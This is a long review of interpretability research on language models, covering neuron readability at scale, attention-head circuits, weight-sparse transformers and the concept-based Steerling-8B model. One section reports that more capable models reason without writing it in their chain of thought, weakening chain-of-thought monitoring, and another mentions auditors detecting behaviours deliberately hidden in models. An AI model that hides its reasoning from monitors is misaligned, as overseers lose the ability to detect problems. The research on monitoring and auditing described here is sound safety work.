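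Goodfire's technical study came after these comments. It partly addresses Potts's complaint by replacing a hunch about neurons with measurements, but it does not address Hilton's. Someone could have an accurate description of every neuron in the model that reads Ana's letter and still not know why it refused her, because the refusal depends on how thousands of neurons act together.

The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong author testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results are based on. People want to interpret models largely to anticipate unexpected behaviour, and descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail in the situations that produce such behaviour. The author suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to break a model's rules, and on invented patterns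 that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The author also proposes that any explanation should help people predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through extra training. So readable neurons can provide evidence about particular behaviours even without a full explanation of the model.

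### How many neurons does one token take?

All of Goodfire's published figures on weak activations come from one model, so they don't show what happens as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9%, as in Goodfire's study, and measured how many neurons the model had to keep for each token.

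Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The number rose in all four families of ordinary models, meaning those without experts:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
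|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the model did, but there are still far too many for a person to read. At one minute per neuron, reading those needed for a single token would take about 230 hours for the smallest Gemma 3 model and nearly 4,800 hours for the largest.

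Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because they asked an easier question. Their circuit only has to reproduce a model's choice between two forms of a verb, with all other neurons held at their averages. The neurons that inneratom-ai counted have to preserve nearly everything about the model's predictions, with all others set to zero. So a narrow question about a large model may have a short answer even when a full account of how it predicts one token would be enormous.

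The group also found that Goodfire's headline figure leaves out the one expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that processes every token, which Goodfire left untouched. With that expert included and all the active neurons ranked together, the model has to keep about 12% of them instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted similar tokens into the same expert. The group has not yet checked whether this is also true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

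Single neurons do not seem to become less readable as models grow, and in Cammarata's image networks they became more specific. But a reader has to take more neurons into account in a larger model.

### Attention and the size of circuits

A circuit is easier to study if a few components account for most of its behavior. Earlier evidence suggested that such circuits become rarer as models grow. Venkatesh cites a 2025 finding by Lindsey and colleagues that circuits in larger language models are denser and harder to isolate. Venkatesh also cites a 2023 study of a 70-billion-parameter model, in which the standard techniques still worked but researchers only partly understood the components they found.

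Venkatesh suspected that the type of attention matters more than size. A language model moves information between tokens through many attention heads. Each head uses queries (what it is looking for), keys (what each token offers) and values (the information it copies). In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values. In grouped query attention, which engineers introduced to save memory, several heads share them:

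Heads per group = number of query heads / number of key-value heads

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads in each layer, so each group has seven heads.

The study compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped kind. All six performed three tasks:

- **Names:** complete "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary".
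- **Repetition:** after a random sequence in which B follows A, predict B when A appears again.
- **Facts:** complete statements such as "The capital of France is". The full set had 493 facts.

Venkatesh switched off attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80% of its performance on the task. A low number means a compact circuit. He tested facts twice, once with the facts that all three models in a family knew and once with all the facts that the particular model knew:

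| Model | Names | Repetition | Facts known to the whole family | Facts known to this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | could not do the task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The difference between the families is much clearer than any effect of size. Among the Pythia models, size has no consistent effect. From the middle model to the largest, the number of heads rises from 50 to 93 on the facts that the whole family can recall, but falls from 36 to 4 on the facts that each model can recall. The Qwen2.5 circuits stay the same for both sets of facts, so a monitoring tool based on one of these circuits might work more consistently.

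However, the type of attention may not be the cause. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data, their training methods and the way they split text into tokens. For the facts, he also gave Pythia sentences to complete but asked Qwen2.5 questions. To isolate the effect of attention, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in their type of attention.

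Some of the compactness may also come from how heads are counted. Disabling one shared key-value head in Qwen2.5-7B affects seven query heads. If each of its six steps in the repetition task disabled seven heads, the total would be 42, more than the 28 for Pythia-6.9B. The results for facts would still hold after this correction in most cases, since seven is far below 93.

A more serious problem is that in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both names and facts is in the first layer. Disabling all the attention in that layer cut accuracy on facts by 97.2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 92.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. Perhaps a single head carries these circuits, or perhaps every task depends on the first layer and disabling it breaks the model. As a check, Venkatesh disabled random heads in middle layers, which caused no damage. Disabling the same first-layer head during unrelated tasks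 would have been more informative.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had more compact circuits by this measure than a Pythia model a fifth of its size, which makes it hard to argue that circuits must spread out as models grow. The study doesn't establish that large models generally have compact circuits, because all six models are small by the standards of 2026 and the tasks are much simpler than deciding on a loan application. Venkatesh notes that most leading models use grouped or similar attention, so researchers could repeat the test on larger ones with public weights.

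### Reasoning that stays unwritten

The trend is worse for written reasoning. Lindsey (December 2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought. He also cited a report by OpenAI that reading the chain of thought detects problems less effectively in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol.

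More capable models can do more reasoning without writing it down, whether or not they are also larger. A model that can only multiply two long numbers step by step has to write out the steps, and a reader can check them. A more capable model may get the answer without writing anything, or write a few lines that play little part in the calculation. Its chain of thought can contain no false statements and still leave out most of the reasoning. Earlier studies found that chains of thought tend to be faithful when a model needs them to do the task, so as models need them for fewer tasks, people have good grounds to trust them on fewer tasks.

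If Ana's lender replaced its language model with a more capable one, the new model might assess her letter without writing out any intermediate steps. The old model might have had to write out a comparison of her income and debt first, which an auditor could have read.

Reading the model's internal activations could make up for some of the loss. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a technique that shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, even if it never does. It revealed reasoning that did not appear in the models' output. But they found that the representations a model can report on are only a small part of its processing, most of which is automatic, so the method probably doesn't reveal all of a model's unwritten reasoning.

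Lindsey gives the decline of written reasoning as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. The team used to focus on the long-term aim of fully understanding a model by breaking it into parts. It now puts more effort into methods that could help with safety within about 18 months, including monitoring what models don't write down and finding the causes of particular cases of misbehaviour.

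### Self-explanations in larger models

Models can also explain their own answers in writing, and the evidence on how these explanations change with model size is mixed. Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models were much better at editing a text so that their own answer changed, but Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found that more capable models were not clearly better at finding the smallest edit needed to change their answer.

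Both results make sense if larger models have better general knowledge of the task but not much more information about their own behaviour. A model with good general knowledge of film reviews can turn a positive review into one that almost any reader, including the model itself, would classify as negative. To find the exact income at which its own answer changes, a model needs information about its own behaviour, not just general knowledge of incomes. The later test with swapped explanations fits this reading, because other models' explanations were nearly as useful as a model's own for predicting its answers.

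Larger models' explanations of their own decisions may therefore be roughly right more often, but there is no good evidence yet that these explanations can identify precisely what the decisions depend on.

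## What does it cost to build a language model that is interpretable by design?

Researchers use attribution graphs, neuron descriptions and self-explanations to try to explain language models trained mainly to perform well. Some researchers instead change the training so that the model is easier to explain. OpenAI removed most of the connections in small models. Guide Labs, an AI company, split the predictions of an 8-billion-parameter model into contributions from concepts, many of them named. OpenAI's design explains more of the computation, but it takes far more compute and has only worked in very small models.

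### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to continue Python code. During training, they forced nearly all of the weights to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron interacts with only a few other parts of the network.

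After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each part of the model and sets the rest to zero. It starts with all the weights and usually reduces the number it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They gave every node (a neuron or another unit of similar size) an on-off switch, and adjusted the switches to minimise both the errors and the number of nodes left on. Nodes that were off stayed fixed at their average activation. The circuit consists of the nodes left on and the nonzero weights between them.

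Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary, dense one that predicted code about equally well. On average, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. They also ran the test in reverse, switching off only the circuit, which severely damaged performance on the task.

### How a model closes a quotation mark

Python programmers can open a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark, but they have to close it with the same kind. One sparse model's circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in three steps:

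1. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
3. The copied signal raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The diagram therefore shows completely how the model does the task, but not everything these components do.

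A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, rather than counting the brackets. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability.

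This is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, because the researchers used the explanation to predict a failure. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Leo Gao (2025) describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". An attribution graph explains one output token for one prompt, while the bracket circuit explains how the model handles a whole type of input.

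However, Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day.

### What sparsity costs

Setting more of a model's weights to zero, while keeping the total number of weights fixed, makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. The connections are then spread over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer of them, and training can arrange them in more ways.

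This result contradicts the idea that larger models must be harder to interpret, but only for models of this kind. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, for both training and running, as dense models of the same capability.

Much of this inefficiency comes from the hardware. AI chips are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a block save no time. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units for dense blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the units for everything else perform about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. A follow-up note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and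 weight sparsity*, calls the expense "a terrible cost" and describes having to train a new model as a drawback.

Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task. Gao and colleagues suggest building such sparse models for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, because explaining everything a leading model does would be too expensive.

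### Are the small circuits faithful?

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but also found evidence that the circuits do not match the model's real computation. This can happen because the search rewards any set of nodes that does the task while the rest of the model is frozen. The full model may do the task differently when its other parts are active.

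Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values the model produces on other text, and their circuits do not fully pass it. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses sparse models because their circuits are easier to extract and compare, but treats the level of sparsity as one factor that can affect the conclusions.

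### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the weight may have other uses. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could cover a weight's role in all the text a model normally handles.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model looked at those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied:

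Recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

If removing the weight raises the loss by 4 units, and restoring it only where the rule applies leaves the loss 1 unit above its original value, recovery is 0.75, the minimum needed to pass. Restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply must recover no more than 0.25. The rule must also apply to at most half of all positions, because a rule that applied everywhere would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

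The strictest version of the test required a rule to work reliably across ten new samples of text:

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new sample | Passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and were trained on the same stories. Sparsity raised the share of explainable weights about sixfold. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points on the less strict tests, but did not change how the four models ranked. Even if ordinary models have readable neurons, as Cammarata argues, hardly any of their individual weights could be explained in this test.

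At least 85% of the weights that have an effect in the sparse models failed the strict test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of all weights are explainable if zero weights are counted, but zero weights do nothing. Even a rule that passes shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes. However, the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so some of the weights that failed may have a simple role that the rules could not express.

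### Splitting predictions into concepts

Guide Labs released its model in February 2026 with the announcement *Steerling-8B*. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) followed in August with the full technical account, including how the model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Steerling is a diffusion language model, so it starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens and fills them in, instead of always writing from left to right.

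The developers first needed a list of concepts. A language model tagged passages from 6.6 million documents, and a program merged about 500 million tags into roughly 33,000 named concepts, ranging from broad subjects such as politics to tones such as sarcasm. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, then labelled the 1.5 trillion tokens of training text passage by passage. This labelling probably added only 2% or 3% to the training compute.

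An ordinary language model summarises the text in a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and converts it into a score for each possible token. Steerling first splits the hidden state into three parts, so that:

Score of a token = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each concept has a fixed direction, which the model multiplies by how active the concept is. Training teaches the model to activate each named concept where the text is labeled with it. The model also learns roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts of its own, according to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, and people can try to name one by looking at which words it makes more likely. After a second phase of training, each prediction uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

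Suppose Steerling read Ana's letter and wrote "refused". The score for that word might be the sum of 1.5 points from named concepts such as debt, 2.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the residual. This breakdown is an exact local explanation of the last step of the computation, whereas LIME could only approximate that step.

The residual is whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up exactly to the original hidden state. The design therefore does not restrict what the model can output, and the argument that a restricted class cannot contain a better model doesn't apply. The loss in performance comes from training the model to satisfy additional goals. Guide Labs also tried removing the residual to force every prediction through the concepts, but kept it because the model lost too much capability.

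The rest of the network, which computes how active each concept is, is still a black box. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

### Who measured the interpretability?

Guide Labs designed Steerling and also chose the four measures of its interpretability:

| Measure | What it tests | Better | Main training | Second phase | Instruction training |
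|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Does the model detect the labelled concepts in new text? | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Do named and unnamed concepts carry separate information? | lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | How much of a score comes from concepts instead of the residual? | higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment | Do the words a concept promotes match its name, on a scale from 1 to 5? | higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

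Concept contribution is the easiest to misread:

Concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

For the word "refused" in Ana's case, this gives 4 / 4.5 = 0.89, about the same as the finished model's average. But named concepts supply only a third of that score, so a model could do well on this measure while relying mostly on concepts that nobody has named.

The first two measures are also training goals, and training encourages the third. Good scores show that the training worked, but they are weak evidence that people can understand the model. Concept alignment is more informative because no training goal rewards it directly, although a language model judges it.

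Guide Labs tested the concept names on people. Annotators saw only words that are unusually common in passages with a given concept and wrote their own names for it. In a blind comparison, people rated Guide Labs' names 3.98 out of 5 on average, the annotators' names 3.50 and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. The names therefore make sense to people, but the test does not show that the model uses each concept only for what its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. An auditor who saw "sports" in an explanation could miss discrimination, just as one might with the surnames in the St George's program.

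For weight-sparse models, the developers mainly measured interpretability by counting the connections in a circuit, though they admit this count does not fully capture it. But they released their models and circuits, and outsiders have already tested them. The figures for Steerling all come from Guide Labs, which has also released its models, so others can check the figures.

### Does the cost grow with scale?

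Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without concepts, across a thousandfold range of compute. For each kind, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each compute budget C:

Lowest loss = a × C^α

For the left-to-right models, α was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 13% and 15%. For the diffusion models, α was −0.053 and −0.072, so the same increase lowers it by about 11% and 15%.

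The list of concepts is the same size for every model, so the concept module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling. This handicap shrinks as models grow, which makes the curve for models with concepts steeper but does not mean they will eventually overtake the others. Madsen and colleagues conclude that concepts impose a small, fixed penalty instead of a growing one. Their data support this over the range they tested, but Steerling's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 they had predicted from the small models.

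All four interpretability measures improved with compute in both kinds of model. Steerling again fell slightly short of some predictions, with a concept contribution of 0.876 instead of 0.915 and a concept alignment of 3.77 instead of 3.87. Its independence loss was better than predicted before instruction training, which made it worse.

### How far behind are these models?

Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, averaging about 58%. After instruction training, the gap to the better models was wider. On six benchmarks, Steerling averaged 33.6%, compared with 54.7% for LLaDA 8B, which is also a diffusion model. All the comparison models are small and older, so Steerling is much further behind the best current models.

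The gap is not a clean measure of how much interpretability reduces performance. Steerling had less compute, and Madsen and colleagues blame some of its weaknesses on too little mathematics and code in the training data and on hiding too many tokens late in training. Isolating the effect of interpretability at this size would require training an otherwise identical model without concepts.

| | Weight-sparse transformers | Steerling-8B |
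|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | 100 to 1,000 times as much for equal capability | A concept module with 4% of the parameters, plus labelling |
| Size reached | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 8 billion parameters |
| Tested on | 20 simple choices in Python code | General benchmarks |
| Still unexplained | Complex behaviour and most nonzero weights | Most of the network, the residual and many unnamed concepts |

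### Which explanations improve?

Weight sparsity mainly improves global explanations of particular behaviours. People can also use a circuit to predict which inputs will make the model fail, as with the long lists, and then check those counterfactuals on the full model. But nobody has shown that this works for anything as complicated as judging a loan application.

Steerling mainly improves local explanations. It can also use integrated gradients to show which words of a letter influenced the output. Guide Labs uses the marker for a hidden token as the baseline. Because this marker appears throughout training, the letter is not compared with an input unlike anything in the training data. The limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for integrated gradients still apply.

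The list of named concepts is a partial global explanation, and people can change a concept's strength to see how the output changes. Guide Labs tested this on 72 random concepts. A language model scored the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. After the second phase of training, strengthening a concept scored 1.25 for expression and 1.06 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt, which Guide Labs tried on the earlier version, scored 0.91 for expression and 1.59 for quality.

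If Ana's lender used Steerling, it could weaken the model's concept of debt and see whether the output still rejected her application. That would test a counterfactual about the model's internal state, but Ana can change only her circumstances and what she writes. To find out whether a smaller debt would get her the loan, someone would still have to change the figure in her letter and run the model again.
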